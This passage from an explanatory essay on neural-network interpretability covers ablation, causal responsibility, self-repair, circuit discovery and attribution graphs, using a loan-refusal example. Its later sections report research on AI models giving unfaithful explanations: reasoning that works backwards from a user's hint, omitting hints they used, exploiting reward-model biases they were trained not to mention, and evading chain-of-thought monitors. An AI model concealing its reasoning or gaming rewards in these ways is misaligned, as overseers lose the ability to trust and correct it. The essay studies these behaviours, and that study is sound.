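For the applicant with both problems, ablating g1 reduces the score to 0 and turns the refusal into an approval. Ablating g2 changes nothing because it is already 0. If she had a clean payment record, the lender would still refuse her, because g1 would be 0 and g2 would be ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. The ablations therefore don't show that her missed payments caused the refusal.

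The two results differ because g2 also takes a as an input. When an engineer sets g1 to 0, g2 still receives a = 1 and stays off. When the applicant's record changes instead, g1 turns off and g2 turns on. No real applicant with b = 1 could produce the ablated network's state, because g1 = 0 requires a clean payment record and g2 = 0 requires a bad one.

A lender could also swap the roles of the two inputs and compute ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b). This is again the larger of a and b, so every applicant gets the same score as before. In this network, however, the neuron that passes the but-for test takes only short employment as input. If two lenders used these two networks and chose their reasons by ablation, they would send this applicant letters with different reasons, despite the identical scores.

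### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew about such cases long before neural networks. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. The but-for test implies that neither rock broke the bottle. In another well-known case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, but most people would say that only Suzy broke it. Philosophers call this preemption.

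The applicant's refusal looks like overdetermination if we consider only the network's inputs and outputs, because each of her problems is enough to cause it. But the computation inside the second loan network looks like preemption, because her missed payments turn g1 on and keep g2 off, so her short employment doesn't contribute to the refusal.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles both cases. Roughly, a fact can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it in suitably changed circumstances. Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a number in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004):

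degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

A fact's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

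For the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1, the refusal would depend on her missed payments if her employment record were clean. That is one change, so k = 1, and missed payments and short employment each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. These match her Shapley values, but degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 1. For the applicant with 20 problems at a lender that refuses anyone with ten or more, the refusal would depend on any one problem only after ten others were removed, so each problem has a degree of 1/11.

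This seems a fair account of her case, but it treats the network as a closed box. The definition also allows hidden neurons to count among the facts, and holding a neuron at the value it really had doesn't count as a change. The results are then quite different:

- In the second loan network, hold g2 at 0 and take away the missed payments. The score falls to 0 with no other change, so missed payments get 1.
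- In the same network, short employment gets 0. It can raise the score only through g2, and the definition requires a cause to keep producing the outcome even when neurons go back to their actual values. With g2 back at 0, short employment has no effect.
- In the original loan network, hold h2 at 1 and take away either problem. Then h1 falls from 2 to 1 and the score from 1 to 0, so each problem gets 1.

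| Facts included | Missed payments | Short employment |
|---|---|---|
| inputs and decision only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| hidden neurons of the original loan network | 1 | 1 |
| hidden neurons of the second loan network | 1 | 0 |
| hidden neurons of the mirror network | 0 | 1 |

All four rows apply the same definition to the same applicant, and which row is best depends on who is using the explanation. An engineer who wants to repair the second loan network needs to know that g2 was off. The applicant has little reason to care whether the lender ended up with that network or its mirror, because both would give her the same decision whatever she did. The top row therefore suits her better.

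### Neurons that stand for several things

Real networks rarely have a neuron as easy to interpret as g1. A feature such as short employment is often spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features. One reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has to keep track of three facts about an applicant but has only two neurons, without ReLU, to hold them. It could give each fact its own direction, or pattern of values:

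| Fact | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| Short employment | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| High debts | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect a fact by multiplying the two values by that fact's pattern, adding the products and applying ReLU. For an applicant whose only problem is short employment, the detector for short employment gets about 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The other two detectors get about −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. So two neurons can hold three facts without confusion as long as the facts seldom occur together. If an applicant has both missed payments and short employment, the two patterns partly cancel, and the detectors for those facts get only 0.5 each.

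Ablating the second neuron gives short employment and high debts the same pattern, (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable. Ablating the first neuron erases the pattern for missed payments and weakens the other two by a quarter. Both ablations affect short employment, but each also affects at least one other fact.

Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two internal values and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

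Nguyen considers this kind of problem more serious than complexity alone. Chemists also study complicated systems, but they can usually tell whether a question is about atoms or cells. In deep learning, it is often unclear whether a behaviour is due to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the training data.

### Later layers that compensate

The but-for test can also fail when ablating one component changes what others do. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into scores for the possible next tokens. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the chosen token's score. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the outputs of all later layers change in response. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation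 removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can partly compensate when an earlier layer is ablated. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

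McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads, though they note that the network's output still suffers on average. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages it to develop backups. This model was trained without dropout, so that can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the components that would take over. This is the same puzzle as in the Suzy and Billy example, and they suggest approaching it with Halpern's theory of causation.

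Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on a set of facts. When a head is removed, its direct effect predicts how far a token's score should drop. They define self-repair as this expected drop minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to a token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was only partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a head that had been adding to it.

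Part of this self-repair comes from a rescaling step rather than from another component taking over. Just before a model computes its final scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, and they doubt that the rest has a single clear explanation.

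*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a network can seem to repair the damage from an ablation when a later component is only following the same formula as before. Suppose component c adds 1 to a score, and a later component r always subtracts 0.7 times whatever c produces. Together they contribute 0.3 in the intact network. If an engineer ablates c, r has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 0.3, although c had added 1 directly. It looks as if r repaired 70% of the damage, even though its formula did not change.

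After a single ablation, this and a backup that switches on in an emergency would leave the same score, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the intervention. They took pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false, and asked four language models for a verdict. In each model they had found one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a range of values on a scale where 1 is the actual value, −1 is the value from the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between them. At each setting, they measured how much later components contributed.

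Most of those components' contributions changed in a nearly straight line as the signal weakened, whereas the contributions of emergency backups should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons in the way that r works against c. Lines fitted at three points on the scale also predicted held-out results at intermediate points, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

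This scale also shows why a component can pass the but-for test with one standard ablation and fail it with another. In the second loan network, g1 is 1 for the applicant with both problems and 0 for someone with neither. Setting g1 to 0 is therefore a full swap, at −1 on the scale. The applicant then gets the loan, so g1 passes the test. Another standard ablation replaces a component with its average value. The average of g1 over the four corner cases is 0.5, which is 0 on the scale. The applicant's score is then exactly 0.5 and the lender refuses her, so g1 fails the test.

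The new account is persuasive, but only for a narrow set of cases. Ahmad and colleagues tested one-word verdicts and chose components whose weights were visibly connected to words such as "true" and "wrong". They claim a linear relationship only within the range of values that occur naturally. They also tried the account on a well-known GPT-2 task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the rule. The erratic results that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text may need further explanations.

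### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers might expect to change an output most easily by editing the component responsible for it, and in many studies they have used successful edits to confirm that they had found the right component. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a model. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1%. Researchers then copied the original values back into a few neighbouring layers at a time. Layers that restored more of the probability seemed to carry more information about the fact.

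They changed facts mainly with ROME, which alters the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new answer. They compared the two methods on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

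When Hase and colleagues edited facts, the average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy input, the last of which closely resembles the tracing procedure. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

The second loan network shows that editing a neuron can reverse a decision the neuron did not cause. The neuron g2 contributes nothing to the refusal of the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1. But if an engineer gives g2 a bias of 1 and changes its weight in the final sum to −1, g2 becomes ReLU(1 − 1 + 1) = 1 and the score becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so the applicant gets the loan. The edit shows that g2 can override g1, but it would be a mistake to infer that g2 had caused the refusal.

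Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers of a language model could store a given fact, that some of them happen to, and that an edit to one layer can override what others have added. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a forward pass, which need not be where people can best intervene. This seems right, so tracing may still be accurate. Their experiments covered short factual sentences and two fairly small models, so tracing could be a better guide to where to intervene for other kinds of behaviour.

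### Several circuits for one behaviour

Single components are often the wrong unit to study, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of components that produce a behaviour together. But a network can contain several circuits that produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a lender puts the second loan network and its mirror side by side and adds up all four neurons:

s = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b)

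The score is now 2 in the three corner cases with a problem and 0 in the other, so the decisions are the same as before. No single neuron reproduces all four decisions, but three different pairs do:

- ReLU(a) and ReLU(b − a), which use short employment as a backup for missed payments
- ReLU(b) and ReLU(a − b), which use missed payments as a backup for short employment
- ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), which simply add the two problems up

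Each pair is as small as possible, so a preference for small circuits doesn't help choose between them. Testing intermediate applicants would separate the adding pair from the other two, but those two always give the same score. A researcher who stopped at the first circuit that worked could describe it perfectly and never learn that the others work too.

This matters less to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, because several explanations can be good enough for that. Someone who wants to know how the network reached its output needs a stricter standard, such as requiring a circuit to pass several kinds of test. Nguyen notes that researchers often propose such explanations after seeing the behaviour, when more than one plausible account can fit it.

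### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even finding one smallest circuit may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks of ordinary layered neurons, like the loan network. It defines a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that still gives the network's output when all the others are removed. The whole network always qualifies, so the question is whether a small sufficient circuit exists.

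For a single input, deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete. Deciding whether removing some small set of neurons would change the output is also NP-complete, so the but-for test becomes hard once it has to search through sets. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation of the smallest sufficient circuit.

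Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. Researchers believe this problem belongs to a harder class than 3-SAT, so they can't simply use the good programs that exist for solving problems like 3-SAT. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why published circuits sometimes match a network on the test examples but fail on others.

An easier problem is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that is indispensable to it. An engineer can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last neuron removed is indispensable to it. For the applicant with both problems at the second lender, removing g1 first changes the decision immediately, so the circuit is g1 and g2, with g1 indispensable. This answer is correct, but it includes g2, which did nothing. Removing g2 first would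 have given g1 alone.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that existing automated tools, which also remove components one at a time, solve this easier problem. That would explain why the tools find useful circuits but their results often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

As with verification, these are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise.

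### Responsible sets and directions

Despite these difficulties, some part of a network may still be responsible for its output. If one component is a backup for another, an engineer can ablate both. A lender that suspects ten neurons can test every combination of them in 1,023 forward passes, and Adolfi and colleagues confirm that such checks are feasible when there are few candidates. With 30 neurons, the check would take about a billion passes.

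A direction may also be responsible when no single neuron is. In the example with three facts in two neurons, an engineer can subtract the part of the two values that lies along the direction for short employment. This removes short employment completely and leaves the other two facts at 75% of their strength, so the network can still detect them. Ablating either neuron did more damage and was less precise. Researchers now train separate sparse models to find such directions in language models. However, Ahmad and colleagues mention an unresolved dispute over whether replacing the values along a direction can work by activating a pathway that the network wasn't using.

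Some behaviours are also concentrated in surprisingly few neurons. In the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues traced much of the true-or-false verdict to one neuron in layer 18. Replacing that neuron's value with its value on the paired statement reduced their measure of the model's preference for the right answer by 52.7%, from 7.78 to 3.67. In the other three models, swapping two neurons together reduced it by 53.9% to 56.6%. A full swap both removes a neuron's support for the right answer and adds support for the wrong one, so setting the neuron halfway between the two values would presumably have had a smaller effect.

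The Llama neuron raises the scores of words such as "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "false". Finding it is a success for the but-for test, but doesn't reveal what in the statement led the model to its verdict. The score s in the loan network is a more extreme example. Setting s to 0 turns every refusal into an approval, so s passes the test for every refused applicant. If the lender told an applicant that s was responsible, she still wouldn't know which of her problems had raised it.

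## Tracing one output through a language model, and the model's own account of it

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing one output of a language model back through the intermediate steps to the words of the prompt. The method produces a diagram that Anthropic calls an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

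A much easier way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it for one. The loan network can only output a score, but Claude will write a fluent paragraph about how it reached an answer. Researchers can use attribution graphs to check some of those paragraphs against the computation.

### How to build an attribution graph

Besides its attention layers, a language model has layers of ordinary neurons, like h1 and h2 in the loan network, that process the information at each token. A single neuron usually represents several things, so Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a second program to imitate the neuron layers.

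This program, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of units called features. A feature reads the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises the program for predicting the neurons' output wrongly and for having many features active at once. As a result, few features are active at any token, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas. The program for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 are active at each token.

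Researchers can then put the program in place of the neurons and run prompts through this replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, the replacement by itself gave the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts, though they had left out the easiest ones. To study one prompt, they therefore record the gap between the neurons' real output and the program's prediction at every layer and token, and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from the original run. With both corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original.

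According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the features fail to capture. Suppose a replacement for the loan network has one feature, "has a problem", which adds 1 to the score if a + b is at least 0.5:

| Applicant | Feature gives | Error node gives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.3 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
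| a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three scores are right, but in the last row the feature contributes nothing and the error node does all the work.

The next step is to measure how strongly each feature affects later ones. Each arrow in the graph has a size:

effect = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

Normally these effects wouldn't add up, because a change in one feature could change which tokens the attention layers draw on. Ameisen and colleagues prevent this by holding fixed the attention patterns and the rescaling step that caused some of the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The total input to a feature is then the sum of its incoming arrows. If arrows of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 lead to a feature, its input is 1.4, and the earlier feature with the 1.2 arrow contributed most.

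Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes features that have little influence on the output, whether directly or through other features. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth, while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. Hundreds may still remain, so people sort them by hand into groups that do the same job. In a graph about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the sorting, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

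The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers turn a group of features up or down in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the diagram predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence in its training data, or it might have first identified the state as Texas.

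The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that lead the model to name a capital. Together, these groups activate features that favour the word "Austin". On the shorter route, the Dallas features favour "Austin" directly.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

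This swap is better evidence than an ablation. Suppressing a component can ruin an answer for many reasons, but it is hard to see why replacing the Texas features with California ones would produce California's capital unless the model uses those features to look up the capital. The Texas step isn't the whole explanation, because there is also a shorter route, and Lindsey and colleagues stress that the graph simplifies the real mechanism considerably. Still, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a short description of a computation with billions of steps, and the swap could have refuted it but didn't.

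### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained person can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph covers only one token of the answer, so a 300-token answer would need 300 graphs unless someone could tell in advance which tokens mattered.

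Some graphs are useless because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three years, with 1945 as option B. The model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model selected 1945, because attention had done that step. A lender could easily get a graph like this if it gave a language model a file and a list of possible decisions to choose from.

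Error nodes can also hide the important step. When someone used garbled spelling to ask the model for password-stealing software, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Another problem is that the graphs normally show only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because it is off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to explain why these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing a prompt about a famous person with one about an unknown person. They needed a comparison before they could look for the difference, as with van Fraassen's "why" questions.

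People can also misread what a feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find such mistakes by running the model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so mistakes about features for refusals are presumably harder to catch.

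The tests have limits. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In some tests, the method also guarantees that features in earlier layers will respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

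### Replications and critics

Anthropic released software for making these graphs for publicly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later reported that several teams had reproduced many of the original findings. For instance, the small model Gemma-2 2B also used both the route through Texas and the shortcut on the Dallas question. By then, users of the website Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs.

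The group describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The graphs are also much less complete than the trace of a forward pass, because people have pruned and relabelled them.

A more serious criticism is that the replacement may skip steps that the original takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this for a small network whose mechanism was known. The replacement turned a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results.

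The penalty for active features helps explain this. In Ameisen and colleagues' formula, a feature's penalty depends on the combined size of everything it writes, calculated like the diagonal of a rectangle. Suppose the program has to write with strength 1 to each of two layers:

- Two separate features have sizes of 1 each, which add up to 2.
- One early feature that writes to both layers has a size of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

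The full formula also levels off for large values, which further reduces the penalty on the single feature. Training might therefore produce a Dallas feature that writes "Texas" at one layer and "Austin" at a later one, even if the original model gets "Austin" only from "Texas". The graph would then contain a shortcut that the model doesn't use. The California swap is reassuring because it was done in the original model, but it doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on the shortcut.

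Ameisen and colleagues knew of this risk. They found a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen, that their method reduced to features in the first layer. The reduction made the graph easier to read but possibly less faithful.

### Towards general mechanisms

Making graphs for many similar prompts is one way to get beyond single outputs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to test whether models plan ahead. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In the largest of the five Qwen-3 models they traced, features for "accountant" were already active at this point and raised the probability of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched such features off, the models did worse on the "an" examples. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it belonged, and the two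 smallest always wrote "a".

They also had the models complete rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before it began a line ending in that word, and that these features influenced the words leading up to it. When Lindsey's team suppressed the features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The Qwen-3 models often represented a rhyming word early, but it seldom influenced the rest of the line. An auditor therefore can't assume that a mechanism found in one model also exists in another.

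*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images as input. The method still works on one prompt at a time and needs human experts to derive the final circuit.

In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025), OpenAI trained a language model with almost all its weights set to zero, rather than imitating a finished model with a simpler one. Each neuron in the trained model therefore has only a few connections. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the text.

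This circuit explains how the model handles the task in general, without relying on a replacement model that might differ from the original. But Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability.

| Work | Model | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | mostly single outputs |
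| Ameisen and colleagues | an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | single outputs, and two-digit addition in general |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | mainly GPT-2 and models with 1 to 2 billion parameters | single outputs |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | single outputs, compared across many prompts |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | 4 billion parameters | single outputs |
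| Gao and colleagues | far smaller than commercial models | general mechanisms for simple tasks |

All of these are laboratory studies. The closest to a consequential decision is a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues. They described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a gallbladder problem.

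This is close to what a refused loan applicant would want to know, since it identifies which facts mattered and what the model inferred from them. But that was a textbook case. In another example, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote a sensible medical justification. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had really weighed two diagnoses against each other. They warn against using such tools without a human expert to decide whether to trust a model's medical answers.

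### How the model says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The graph shows a different method, with no part that carries a 1. Its two main parts run side by side. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

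Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was right and the last digit was wrong, which supports the idea of two separate parts. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, which is harder to explain.

Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their replacement models may split such shapes into separate table entries. So the graph may describe the model's method poorly in some respects, but neither it nor the trigonometric account involves carrying a 1.

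The model's explanation would be a good answer from a schoolchild, and it leads to the right sum. Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation differs from the model's actual computation because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If they are right, a lender's language model might also give the reasons loan officers usually write, regardless of what produced its decision.

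### Reasoning that hides a hint

The model explained the sum after giving its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, which is known as a chain of thought. Each new token depends on the text before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, while a later explanation can't.

Lindsey and colleagues traced two such cases. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it computed the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply the result by 5. The model can't compute such a cosine directly, but the user had mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

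When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem always ended at the new suggestion, but on the square root problem the model kept getting the right answer. Anyone can run this test without access to the model's internal values.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used such a test on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were remarks that a professor favoured a certain answer, and others were hidden in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions.

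They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The design of this experiment is as useful as its results to someone who has to explain a decision. A lender could add an irrelevant detail to a loan file, see whether the decision changed, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the detail. This would catch omissions only of details the lender thought to test.

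### When the model needs to write things down

A model can use a hint like "the professor thinks it's C" without writing anything down, so the results on hints may not generalize to harder tasks. Each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can do in one pass. To do a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results and read them in later passes.

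METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, repeated the experiment with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to do a real calculation to use the hint, it almost always wrote the calculation out. Emmons and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models could learn to hide what they were doing on such tasks, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed instructions written by people.

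Researchers can test whether a language model needs written reasoning for a task by damaging that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. On some tasks it often did, while on others the model gave mostly the same answers with or without the reasoning. A typical loan decision might well be a task of the second kind. Nubank's network predicts defaults in one forward pass without writing anything, so a language model might also be able to decide first and write its reasons afterwards.

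These results come from models from 2023 to 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that someone who reads the reasoning is less able to detect what the model is doing. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because reasoning can leave out a lot and still reveal a particular kind of misbehaviour.

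### Whether models can report on their own workings

Some of what a model writes about itself does depend on the relevant internal state. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it couldn't find a definite record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to features for unfamiliar names, which increase the activity of the "can't answer" features. When they artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport at random.

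The same mechanism can go wrong without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for known answers were active, probably because the name was familiar, even though the model lacked the answer. Its reports about its knowledge therefore seem to rest partly on an estimate of what that knowledge is likely to include.

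A model can also learn not to mention what influences its answers. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. One bias favoured poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Inspecting the model revealed something it had learned not to mention, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

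Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal values, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The prompt didn't mention the concept, so the model couldn't have got it from the text. This success rate is far too low to rely on, but it suggests that some self-reports draw on more than imitation.

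Training may improve a model's account of its own output. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats or loans, using randomly chosen weights for attributes such as natural light or quiet surroundings. The models never saw these weights written down, but they could state fairly accurately how much importance they gave to each attribute. Further training on accurate reports made their reports more accurate, including for decisions outside that training.

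Of these studies, this one comes closest to what a lender would want from a model's own account. But Plunkett and colleagues could train the models to report accurately only because they had a separate measure of how much each attribute affected the decisions. A lender could get such a measure by changing one item in the loan file at a time and recording how the decisions changed, but those results would already give it much of the answer without the model's account.

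## Whether accountability requires an explanation, a check or both

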